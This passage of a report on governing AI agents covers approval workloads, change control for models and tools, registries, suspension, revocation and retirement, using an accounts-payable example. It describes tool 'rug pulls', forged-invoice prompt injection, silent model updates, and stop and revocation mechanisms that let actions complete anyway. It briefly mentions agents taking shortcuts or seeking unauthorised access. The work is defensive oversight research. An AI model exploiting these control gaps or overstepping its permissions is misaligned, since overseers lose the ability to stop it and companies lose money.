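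A useful approval request therefore shows what the action will do. For a change of bank details, the clerk should see the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the email that supplied the new one, and the payments due to that account. The clerk also needs choices beyond "yes" and "no", such as approving the change only once or correcting the value. As with Ganesan's passkey approval, the clerk's answer should apply only to the exact call shown. Millstone and colleagues add that a held call should expire if nobody answers in time.

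NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. This may be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which has nothing to do with safety.

### 400 approvals a day or six

The British accounts-payable agent handles 400 invoices a day for six clerks. The company could ask the clerks to approve every invoice, or only changes to bank details and payments above £5,000. Suppose that under the second policy, the clerks review two bank changes and four large payments on a typical day. The times below are also assumptions.

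| | Approve everything | Refer only the riskiest actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 400 | 6 |
| Requests per clerk | About 67 | 1 |
| Time per request | 30 seconds | 10 minutes, including a call to the supplier |
| Total time | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour |

Each clerk would review 67 requests, which is past the point at which Anthropic's testers were blocking only about 5% of dangerous commands. An experienced clerk may well do better with invoices than the testers did with shell commands. But 30 seconds is not enough time to call a supplier, so the clerk would mostly be looking at the same forged document that deceived the agent. Reviewing the shorter list takes less than a third of the time and lets the clerks properly investigate the two changes most likely to send money to a thief.

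However, nobody looks at the other invoices before payment. The forged £1,800 invoice with a real order number would go through unless an automatic rule required proof of delivery. A fraudster who knew the limit could also split a £12,000 claim into three invoices of £4,000. To catch this, the company would need to add up each supplier's payments over several days and refer them to a clerk when the total passed the limit.

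The company also needs to track the number of referrals, and Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when it rises. At 60 referrals a day, the six clerks would need a combined ten hours to make the calls, and some would probably start approving changes without calling. The company can check for this by occasionally submitting a fake change of bank details and seeing whether the clerk makes the call.

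## Approving changes to an agent's model, instructions and tools

A clerk who confirms a new bank account approves a single action. The company also has to approve the agent itself before it handles any invoices, usually based on tests. That approval can go out of date without anyone noticing, because an agent's behaviour can change while its code stays the same.

### Ordinary change control

With ordinary software, developers give each release a version number and test it. Someone else approves the release, and the company installs it on a few machines before the rest. If something goes wrong, administrators restore the previous version. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend much the same for agents: versioning and rollback, an approved list of tools and tool versions, and phased deployment in which an agent gains access and autonomy in steps.

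The procedure assumes that a version that passed its tests will keep behaving the same way until someone releases a new one. This is nearly always true of a payment script. It can be false for an agent even if nobody changes anything, because two runs with the same input may differ. The agent can also change without a code release when:

- the provider updates the model, or the hardware and software that run it;
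- someone edits the agent's instructions;
- the agent adds to its memory;
- the operator of an MCP server rewrites a tool's description;
- the operator changes a tool's code but keeps the description;
- the operator adds a tool.

### Differences between identical runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any differences came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Where the order was stable, the agents were right 90% of the time, compared with 61% where it varied more. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, probably because most were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search, but a difference in a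 payment amount would matter. The final replies almost never matched word for word, so a test should check the tool calls instead of the wording.

Yagubyan used older models with the usual randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and set the randomness setting to zero where they could. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of five runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Scores were still low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than small ones. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026) studied agents that analyse financial data. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions in 12% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

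An agent's average success rate can stay stable across repeated runs even when the results of individual tests change. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the overall success rates of two recent models varied by only about one percentage point between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similarly stable average when it ran a set of 32 coding tests five times with the same agent, but 16 of the 32 tests passed in some runs and failed in others. A company that runs each test only once could therefore approve an agent that it would reject if it repeated the tests.

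### Model updates

Model updates can cause much larger changes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well a passage answers a search query and compared the results with human grades. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model version. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%, and 28% of the grades went from right to wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, only 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong.

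The 28% must be a share of all grades, not of the older model's correct grades as Yu and colleagues describe it. Accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, and 28% of the older model's 58% accuracy is only 16 points. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades the older one had got right. With different instructions, however, the same update slightly improved accuracy, so a result for one agent is weak evidence about another.

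An update can also raise average accuracy while breaking particular cases. When Yu and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from about 23% to 39%, yet 6.7% of the grades went from right to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a sign, such as the new model's confidence, that would reveal which cases an update had broken, but found none that worked across all the tasks. A company therefore has to test the update on its own invoices, including the ones the old model handled correctly.

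Providers normally announce new versions, but they can also change how an existing one behaves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a way to detect this. Every hour, they sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers used a statistical test to check whether they had shifted more than usual. Over about four months, they monitored 189 model addresses and found 37 likely changes across 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the addresses on one large marketplace return these probabilities. For the others, the company can send a fixed set of test invoices each day.

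A different answer on a single day is weak evidence that a provider has silently updated a model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper gives a change in the provider's infrastructure as the suspected cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also have caused the failure. Moving to another provider is a clearer case and should count as a model change, even if the model is nominally the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model.

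### Instructions and memory

The company controls its agent's instructions, so changes to them are the easiest to detect. Before each run, the agent's software can compare the hash of the instructions with the approved hash and refuse to start if they differ. Chauvin and colleagues report that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received answers from a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes both rogue changes and bad updates less likely.

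Even a change to the wording of an agent's instructions needs testing. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased task instructions without changing their meaning, some models did noticeably worse.

The company can't put every memory change through the same process, because the accounts-payable agent may add notes all day. It can instead approve the memory rules in the agent's register entry and regularly search the notes for things that don't belong there, such as bank account numbers. If a new source becomes able to write to memory, the agent needs a new approval.

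Memory also complicates model updates. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a model performed differently when it took over another model's work history than when it started from scratch. In some tasks, a larger model that inherited a smaller one's history showed fewer signs of verifying its work. The paper doesn't establish that the inherited habits caused the change in performance. Still, testing a new model with an empty memory may not predict how it will behave with three months of the old model's notes.

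### Tools that change after approval

In a "rug pull", a tool's operator wins approval for a harmless version and then replaces it with a malicious one. According to *ETDI* (2025), this works because the agent's software typically does not recheck a tool's definition before each use once the user has approved it. An MCP server can send a message announcing that its tools have changed, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol does not require the user to consent again, and that a malicious server would be unlikely to announce the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, adds that current programs don't alert users to changed definitions.

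The best data on how often descriptions change come from *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which followed the official MCP registry for 89 days as it grew to about 19,000 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. At those rates, a company that uses 40 servers would see about five changed entries a month, including one or two with new descriptions, which someone could easily read. However, Bharti measured the registry's short summary of each server, not the longer tool descriptions that a model reads, which may change more or less often.

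Bharti recommends rechecking a server's description whenever the description's hash changes, and periodically checking the whole list. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. It would also miss new servers, which have no history.

A hash of a tool's description does not detect changes in the tool's code. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the tool's answers to a set of test calls when the company approves it. The company later repeats a secret selection of these calls and compares the answers, ignoring fields that naturally vary, such as timestamps. The researchers repeated such calls to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different answers, even though the researchers had fixed the version of every server.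 A mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack, because a bug fix can also change a tool's answers.

In a test with an agent, this method reduced the number of tasks that used corrupted tool results from 15 of 16 to 9. It missed two altered tools because none of the recorded calls triggered the changed behaviour. It would also miss a mail server that gives correct answers while copying each message to an attacker. A company can't test its payment tool this way without a test account, since each call would make a real payment.

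New tools are easier to handle. The agent's software can compare the server's list with the register and hide any unregistered tool, and the enforcement point can refuse calls to it.

### A registry that controls promotion

In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) describe a registry in which test results determine an agent's status. They built it on AWS Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents.

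| State | How an agent enters it | Can other agents find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A developer registers it | No |
| Approved | It passes every test threshold | Only internally, for limited trials |
| Published | It keeps passing, and a person signs off | Yes |
| Deprecated | Its scores fall, a newer version replaces it, or its tests are out of date | Yes with a warning, by the paper's definition; no, in the paper's test |
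| Retired | A grace period ends and nobody uses it | No |

To leave the draft state, an agent must score at least 0.80 for faithfulness to its data, 0.90 for correctness and 0.90 for choosing the right tools, and more than 0.70 for helpfulness. It must also respond within 15 seconds and produce harmful output less than 5% of the time. The 5% limit is far too loose for accounts payable, where an agent handling 400 invoices a day could produce harmful output on almost 20 of them. A new model version enters as a separate draft, and the old version keeps running until the new one passes and gets a higher overall score. If a published agent goes seven days without a test, the system tests it again.

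When an agent searches the registry for another with a particular skill, the search returns only published agents, which keeps drafts and deprecated agents out of new work. But an agent that already has a deprecated agent's address may still be able to call it, and Millstone and colleagues warn that hiding a tool is not enough if it remains callable. The system that issues tokens should therefore also refuse agents that aren't published when it checks the register.

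Kang and Wang tried the system on six agents that answered questions about personnel and employment rules, using invented data and five prompts per agent. The four agents that ran on Claude models reached the published state. The two that ran on Amazon's Nova Pro passed with single questions but did not reach that state, because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in a further test with longer conversations. A company that tested only single questions would have published them.

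The trial showed that the parts connect, which is all Kang and Wang claim. No agent deteriorated in use, so they simulated the demotion, and they tested the seven-day rule by falsifying dates. One Nova Pro agent passed the first round with a correctness score of 0.80, although the threshold was 0.90. Five prompts are too few, because an agent that answers 80% of questions correctly has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five right.

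Registries like this one often use a language model as a judge to score the answers, which adds another component that can change. The models that Yu and colleagues studied were acting as judges. If the provider updates the judge, an unchanged agent may fail, or a faulty one may pass. The company should keep a set of answers that people have marked and check every new version of the judge against it.

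### What a clean test proves

If the accounts-payable agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it processes 300 test invoices without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. If all 300 invoices succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound.

At 400 invoices a day, the agent handles 10,000 in a month of 25 working days. The agent had no failures in the test, but that does not rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean 100 failures a month. An agent that fails on 0.5% of invoices, or 50 a month, still has a 22% chance of passing the test.

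| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this permits in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last row would take three months of the agent's normal workload, so testing alone can't show that serious errors are as rare as a finance department would like. The count also weights all failures equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. A misspelt draft matters much less than a payment to a thief, so payment limits remain necessary however well the agent does in tests.

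The calculation requires independent runs. If the team runs 30 invoices ten times each, it has 300 results. But if the agent's failures depend mostly on the invoice, the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%, because the team has tested only 30 different invoices. Repeated runs still help find invoices that the agent handles correctly only some of the time.

The test cases also need to resemble real ones. Suppose 5% of real invoices are credit notes, the test set has none, and the agent gets half of them wrong. The agent could pass all 300 tests and then fail on at least 2.5% of its real work, or 250 invoices a month. A low failure rate on ordinary invoices is also no evidence that the agent resists prompt injection, because a fraudster will search for an invoice that fools the agent instead of sending a random sample.

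A company can reduce the mismatch by drawing its tests from last month's invoices and adding extra examples of the rare kinds. It can also let the new version process live invoices while the enforcement point records its proposed calls without running them. This produces 300 realistic cases in less than a day. Clerks need to examine only the cases where the old and new versions disagree, although they will miss any error that both versions make. The new version can then handle 5% of the invoices, with a low payment limit. At 20 invoices a day, it will take 15 working days to reach 300.

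Comparing two versions takes more runs than testing one. If the old version fails on 6 of 300 invoices and the new one on 12, the difference could easily be chance, although a real doubling would mean 200 extra failures a month. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", beside pass and fail. It recommends about 100 runs per test scenario and calls the cost prohibitive, since 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs. That seems too pessimistic for an agent that moves money, because 5,000 runs would cost around $570 at the prices Kang and Wang report, about 11 cents for a run and ten automated scores. Testing on invoices would cost more than testing on short questions, but probably less than one wrong payment.

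### Pinning a model version

Many providers let a customer "pin" a model by requesting a particular dated version instead of the latest one. The customer can then keep using the old version while testing the new one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) instead proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. This makes sense if the provider has already switched the agent to the new version, but if the agent is still running on the old one, suspending it stops it from processing 400 invoices a day for no benefit.

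Pinning a model version delays improvements as well as faults. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke rules markedly less often than older ones in simulated customer service, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. A newer model may also resist prompt injection better. But Yu and colleagues found no consistent evidence that newer versions were better at the grading task they tested. New versions can also arrive quickly. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash in three and a half months, so a company that accepted each one automatically would barely finish testing one before the next arrived.

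Pinning is the better default for an agent that can move money, provided someone has a deadline for testing each new version. A month is reasonable for routine updates. When an update fixes a known security flaw, the company can run a shorter test and lower the payment limit until it finishes the full one. The daily checks should continue because the provider could still change what runs under a pinned version name, as the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected suggest.

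### Which changes need a new approval

In the table, a full test means several hundred realistic cases, a set of attacks and a staged release. A short test covers a few dozen of the most important cases.

| Change | How the company finds out | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new host | Provider's notice; version named in the reply | Full test; owner and security team |
| Suspected change behind a pinned version | Daily test invoices; shift in probabilities | Lower limits at once; full test if the shift persists |
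| Reworded instructions | Hash differs from the approved one | Short test; owner and a second person |
| Instructions that add a duty or relax a rule | Hash differs from the approved one | Full test; owner and security team |
| New notes in memory | Log of writes | None for each note; regular searches |
| New source that can write to memory | Changed permissions | Full test; owner and security team |
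| Rewritten tool description | Hash differs from the approved one | Block the tool until someone has read the text and run a short test |
| Changed tool behaviour, same description | Repeated test calls; supplier's notice | Block the tool until someone has found the cause |
| Added tool | Server's list differs from the register | Keep it unavailable until a full test and a review of its permissions |
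| Removed tool or narrower permission | Server's list or policy differs from the register | Short test that the work still gets done |

Blocking a tool can interrupt the agent's work. If the order server's operator corrects a spelling mistake in a description on a Friday evening, the agent may stop matching invoices until Monday. To avoid such interruptions, the company can ask its suppliers for notice of changes, or run its own copy of the server and update it only after a review.

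The team should also rehearse rollbacks, because returning to an older model can introduce new errors. When Yu and colleagues went back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3, about 22% of the grades went from right to wrong. The provider may have withdrawn the old version by the time the team needs it, and instructions since adjusted for the new model may not suit the old one. The team therefore has to restore the model, instructions and tool versions together, and decide what to do with notes the faulty version left in memory. A rollback does not recover payments the agent has already made.

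## Suspending and retiring an agent

A company must stop a faulty agent before rolling back to an earlier version, and closing the agent's program may not be enough. The company can end one run, suspend the agent, revoke its credentials or remove its identity, but each of these steps leaves something in place.

| Action | What it ends | What it leaves | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | The current task | The agent's right to start another | Yes, by starting a new run |
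| Suspending the agent | New runs and new tokens | Identity, memory, queued work, and tokens already issued | Yes |
| Revoking a credential | Later requests that use it | Other credentials, and requests a service has already accepted | Yes, by issuing a new one |
| Removing the identity | The agent's ability to prove who it is | Data, schedules and scripts the agent created | No |

Removing an agent's identity is a poor first step because administrators use its identifier to find its tokens, queued jobs and log entries, and some systems lose that link when someone deletes the account. South treats removing an agent's identity as a separate step from revocation, and compares it to an employee's departure.

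### Four states in the register

Kang and Wang's registry tracks whether an agent has passed its tests. To control access, a company needs only four states:

- A registered agent has an entry and an owner but no access to live systems.
- An active agent may start runs and get tokens.
- A suspended agent can do neither, but keeps its identity, configuration and memory so that it can return.
- A retired agent can't return. Its entry stays in the register as a record, and nobody reuses its identifier.

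| Change of state | Events that cause it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Registered to active | The agent passes its tests | Owner and security team |
| Active to suspended | Suspected attack or fault; unapproved change to the model, instructions or tools; overdue review; no owner; long inactivity | Security team, or the register automatically |
| Suspended to active | Someone has fixed the cause, and an owner has confirmed the entry | Owner and security team |
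| Any state to retired | The work has ended; a replacement has taken over; nobody has claimed a suspended agent within 60 days | Owner, or the head of department if there is none |

The 60 days are only a suggestion. FSI Agent Governance, a community project for financial firms, uses a 90-day inactivity limit. An agent that runs only at year-end would exceed it, but suspending the agent does little harm if the owner can reactivate it in time.

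Suspending the British accounts-payable agent on the day its owner, R. Osei, leaves would send 400 invoices a day to the clerks. The deputy, L. Brandt, can take over at once, and the register can suspend the agent if nobody accepts permanent ownership within 30 days. An agent without a deputy should stop on its owner's last day. If the company dismisses an owner for misconduct, it should suspend the agent until someone has checked what the owner changed.

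When a clerk leaves, the agent can stay active, but the authorisation server has to revoke every token that carries the clerk's authority.

### Closing an employee's account or a service account

When an employee leaves, HR tells IT, which closes the account, but an agent's work, like a service account's, can end without anyone noticing. Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, notes that OWASP ranks improper offboarding among the main risks of non-human identities.

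An administrator who closes a service account can usually find out what else the program using it started by reading the program's code. But an agent may have created sub-agents, schedules or scripts on its own that don't appear in its code.

Kovrr suggests asking whether disabling the agent would require locking out a person. If so, the agent is using that person's credentials. Conversely, closing a departing clerk's account may stop an unregistered agent that six colleagues relied on.

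### What continues after revocation

Revoking an agent's main token may leave other parts of its work in place. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories. A service may already have queued a job. Notes in memory can mislead another agent that reads them, or the same agent when it resumes. A coding agent may also have written a script that exports prices every night under the server's own account. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't affect this script, because it never used them.

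Standard OAuth revocation applies to one token at a time. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a way to revoke an agent's authorisation as a whole, but it is an individual draft that was due to expire on 29 October.

Temporary permissions also need to be ended explicitly. In tests of coding agents, *Lingering Authority* (2026) compared two systems that performed equally well until the task closed. The system that didn't revoke temporary permissions allowed their later reuse in all 10 runs, while the one that revoked them blocked reuse in all 10.

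Suppose a clerk notices just before noon that the accounts-payable agent has paid some invoices twice. The table shows what happens if the security team revokes only the main token.

| Time | Event | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | The agent schedules a second payment of £4,200 for one invoice, and the payment server queues it for 02:00 | A check for duplicate invoices |
| 11:50 | The agent starts a sub-agent to read a long set of attachments, with a token valid until 12:15 | A shorter token would limit it |
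| 12:00 | The security team suspends the agent and revokes its main token | |
| 12:00 to 12:15 | The sub-agent can keep reading attachments | Revoking its token too, if the mailbox server checks for revocation |
| 12:15 | The sub-agent's token expires, and the authorisation server refuses to renew it | |
| 02:00 | The payment server sends the £4,200 | Cancelling the payment, or a new check of the agent's status before paying |

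The 02:00 payment needs no token from the agent, because the payment server accepted the request at 11:40 and pays from its own queue.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that the number of actions the sub-agent can take after revocation is at most its speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. At 20 calls a minute, a 15-minute token allows up to 300 calls. A token valid for only 25 calls would limit the sub-agent to 25, however fast it works.

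The clerks should put the payment queue on hold rather than cancel it all. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) explains that revoking authority ends its future use but does not erase a purchase or promise that someone has already accepted. If the queue contains 90 payments and one is a duplicate, cancelling everything means paying 89 suppliers late. A hold at noon gives the clerks the afternoon to check the queue and release the valid payments.

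### Whether stop functions work

Most agent frameworks have functions for pausing or cancelling a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph 1.2.7, LangGraph for JavaScript 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows (core version 0.14.23), Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0, OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1. The main tests were small programs that used no language model. Each had one approval, cancellation or time limit, and wrote a log entry in place of a real action such as a payment. If a framework had no built-in time limit, Khan used the programming language's.

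| Test | Frameworks that failed | Frameworks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| No other action in the same step runs while a person considers an approval | LangGraph (both versions), LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | None; CrewAI has no approval before an action |
| An action completed before the approval does not run again afterwards | LangGraph (both versions) | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| No action takes effect after the framework reports a cancellation | All six, with at least one kind of tool | None with every kind of tool tested |
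| No action takes effect after a time limit | LangGraph (both versions), Microsoft, CrewAI | LlamaIndex, OpenAI |

Cancellation often fails because the tool runs on a separate worker thread that the framework can't interrupt. The user is told that the run has stopped, while the thread goes on to complete an action such as a payment. LangGraph for Python, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's stopped tools written so that Python could interrupt them. OpenAI's framework also rejects time limits on tools it can't interrupt. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the action has finished.

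For the approval test, Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran before anyone could answer it, but none of the 694 actions that were in later steps or depended on the approval did. Khan describes this as a mismatch between what users would expect and what happens, since the frameworks don't formally promise to pause the whole run.

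Live models requested the triggering combination of actions in 215 of 1,200 runs, and the approval failure occurred every time. Khan wrote the tasks to make that combination possible. The failure did not appear on ordinary customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, because models made their changes one at a time. The study doesn't measure how often the failure occurs in real deployments, but Khan found 13 public incident reports of repeated actions or failed cancellations.

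Switching to Temporal, a system for workflows that must survive crashes, prevented repeated actions, but a cancelled task could still take effect unless it regularly checked in with the server. Khan's own remedy, SoundGate, is an enforcement point outside the framework that every action must be routed through. It blocked every failure in the tests on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

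Communication protocols don't guarantee that an agent will stop. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, can cancel one task but has no command to cancel them all. The recipient of an MCP cancellation may ignore it.

According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a stop should prevent new tools and model requests from starting, withdraw open approval requests, and stop the agent's helpers. The paper adds that the model should later receive a true account of what happened. Otherwise, a suspended agent may resume with a message that someone denied its request when nobody had considered it. The software described in the paper passed tests of the first three requirements, although one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs for an unknown reason.

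### When a revocation is complete

A large system may check permissions at many gateways, each with a saved copy of what the agent may do. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's requests.
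6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

An agent may still have access after an administrator sees a success message at the third or fourth stage. Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 cloud machines with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. When they blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 forbidden calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second deployment. Once the researchers restored the connection, no forbidden call took effect.

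The test shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of enforcement. The figure of 112 does not measure how often revocation fails in practice, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the disconnected gateways. They also tested a live agent on ten tasks, twice each. The gateways refused all 31 later calls when revocation worked normally, but allowed 344 calls when the connection was broken, and these made 145 changes to files or databases.

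To verify that a suspended agent has stopped, a company can require each gateway to confirm the stop instruction and separately check the payment records for new payments. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual draft rather than an adopted standard, proposes a format for evidence that a stop instruction arrived and took effect.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Liu and colleagues check a known set of gateways, but work that has passed through several companies is harder to account for. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines "root-scoped quiescence" for this problem. A root is an original grant of authority, such as Marsh's request to process the day's invoices. The system is quiescent for that root when no listed service can accept a new action under it and someone has accounted for every relevant action accepted earlier.

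1. A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue or extend authority under it.
2. The system finds the work that relies on the grant, including tasks, tokens, queue entries, timers and reservations.
3. Each service installs a "fence" that rejects later requests under the grant.
4. Each service signs a report of the requests it accepted before the fence and the messages it sent or received.
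5. A verifier combines the reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

Two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a task is in transit between them, so each message needs an identifier and a recorded outcome. If a service can't provide the evidence, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

The method also avoids stopping work that is still authorised. If the accounts-payable and expenses agents share a document reader, retiring the accounts-payable agent's authority shouldn't stop the reader's work for the expenses agent. *VERA* (2026) likewise withdraws a single delegation and leaves an agent active if it has another valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang allow a task to continue only after a new authorisation check that doesn't depend on the retired grant.

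A local test system contained 17 cases. In the cases below, a separate program had scheduled an action before the system tried to stop it.

| Method | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelling the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retiring the grant without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retiring the grant and installing a fence | 0 of 2 |
| The same, after a restart or with a program that had outdated information | 0 of 2 |

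All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separate checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. But the actions were harmless entries on one machine, and the tests involved no outside provider. The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete and that each fence works. Few companies today could show that both are true for every vendor their agents use.

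Even a "quiescent" verdict might not stop the £4,200 payment. If the payment server makes no further permission check at 02:00, the method treats the payment as already committed at 11:40. The method's receipt would help a clerk find the payment, but the clerk would still have to cancel it.

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, covers how to verify that an agent has been fully decommissioned. According to Zhu and Wang, it groups the evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks it against a specification written in advance. For the accounts-payable agent, an auditor could ask for proof that its tokens no longer work, its runs have ended, someone has dealt with its scheduled payments, and no active configuration remains. Lee's method checks evidence but doesn't shut anything down, so Zhu and Wang see their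 protocol as a way to produce some of that evidence. If the specification leaves out the payment queue, the auditor could have all the evidence it requires and still miss the 02:00 payment.

### The retirement procedure

A planned retirement can follow these steps:

1. The owner sets a date, names someone to run the retirement and warns everyone who depends on the agent. The register entry lists the weekly cash forecast, for example.
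2. The team lists the agent's credentials, sub-agents, schedules, queued jobs, scripts and stored data. It compares the register with the logs, because the agent may have created things that nobody recorded.
3. The team disables anything that would start when the agent stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent.
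4. The company sends new invoices to the replacement or the clerks.
5. The agent finishes its current invoices by a deadline, and a named person takes over the rest.
6. The team saves the records that auditors may need.
7. Administrators revoke every credential, including those of sub-agents and any keys held by outside vendors, and confirm that each service refuses them.
8. The team removes the agent's schedules and scripts, then erases its memory and working data, apart from the saved records and anything a new owner needs.
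9. Administrators remove the identity and mark the entry as retired.
10. Someone outside the team tests that nothing still acts.

In an emergency, the team should first suspend the agent, revoke its credentials and hold its queued work, even if this leaves invoices half-processed. The team also needs to save the agent's memory and logs before anyone cleans up. FSI Agent Governance recommends briefing the governance committee within 24 hours, then finding the root cause and deciding whether to retire the agent within seven days.

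Published procedures for retiring an agent differ on when to revoke its credentials. Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Decommissioning and Retirement* (2026) calls for revoking them before blocking new requests to the agent, whereas Kovrr recommends first stopping new work and finishing current work. Kovrr's order seems better for a planned retirement because it avoids the duplicate payments that a sudden loss of access can cause.

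The team should keep enough audit records to reconstruct a disputed payment, including the register entry and its earlier versions, the agent's instructions, tool descriptions, permission policies, test results, approvals, logs and a copy of its memory. The team should also keep proof of each revocation, but not the passwords or keys. British companies generally have to keep accounting records for six years, so the logs that explain payments may need to be kept as long. The saved memory may contain personal data, so the team should limit access to it and set a date for deleting it.

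The new owner takes responsibility for the agent's files and unfinished work. A replacement agent should not inherit the old agent's permissions, because it may need fewer. It also should not receive the old agent's memory without a review, because a false note about a supplier, for example, could carry over.

### Testing that nothing still acts

A tester can keep one old credential until the end and use it to make a harmless request to each service, such as reading a test record. Every service should refuse the request. The tester can also send a marked test invoice to the mailbox and check that the retired agent doesn't read it, draft a reply or schedule a payment.

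These tests don't detect scripts that use other accounts, so the team has to search the schedulers, code repositories and cloud accounts for anything the agent created, and check whether its model key is still being used. The team should also repeat the searches that find unregistered agents.

The team then watches the logs long enough to cover the least frequent job it expects, but a year-end script might not run for months, so watching the logs can't replace the search. If a vendor can't confirm that it has stopped the agent's work, the company should record the result as unknown and block the vendor's access from its own side.

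### Figures on orphaned agents

An orphaned agent still has access but no longer has a responsible owner. No reliable count of orphaned agents seems to exist. Roval AI's *Agent decommissioning* cites a figure from the identity-security company Saviynt that orphaned and inactive non-human identities play a part in about 20% of insider-related breaches. That figure covers every kind of software account, not just agents, and doesn't measure how many accounts are orphaned. Saviynt sells products that manage such accounts.

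A KPMG survey of more than 200 senior leaders at large US companies found a 53% adoption rate for agents in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. Many companies will therefore have agents to retire, but the figure doesn't measure how many agents they have abandoned.

A company can get more useful numbers from its own systems by counting the active agents whose owners have left and, separately, the credentials that still work for retired agents. The second number should be zero, but even a diligent owner can miss a credential if a key at an outside vendor was never recorded in the register.

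## Detecting harm done with valid permissions

An agent can do damage even when its register entry is accurate, its credentials are valid and an enforcement point checks every call. The forged £1,800 invoice is one example. Such harm can arise when the agent misunderstands a request, reaches a goal by a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose, combines steps that would be harmless separately, or seeks access that nobody gave it.

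### The Replit database

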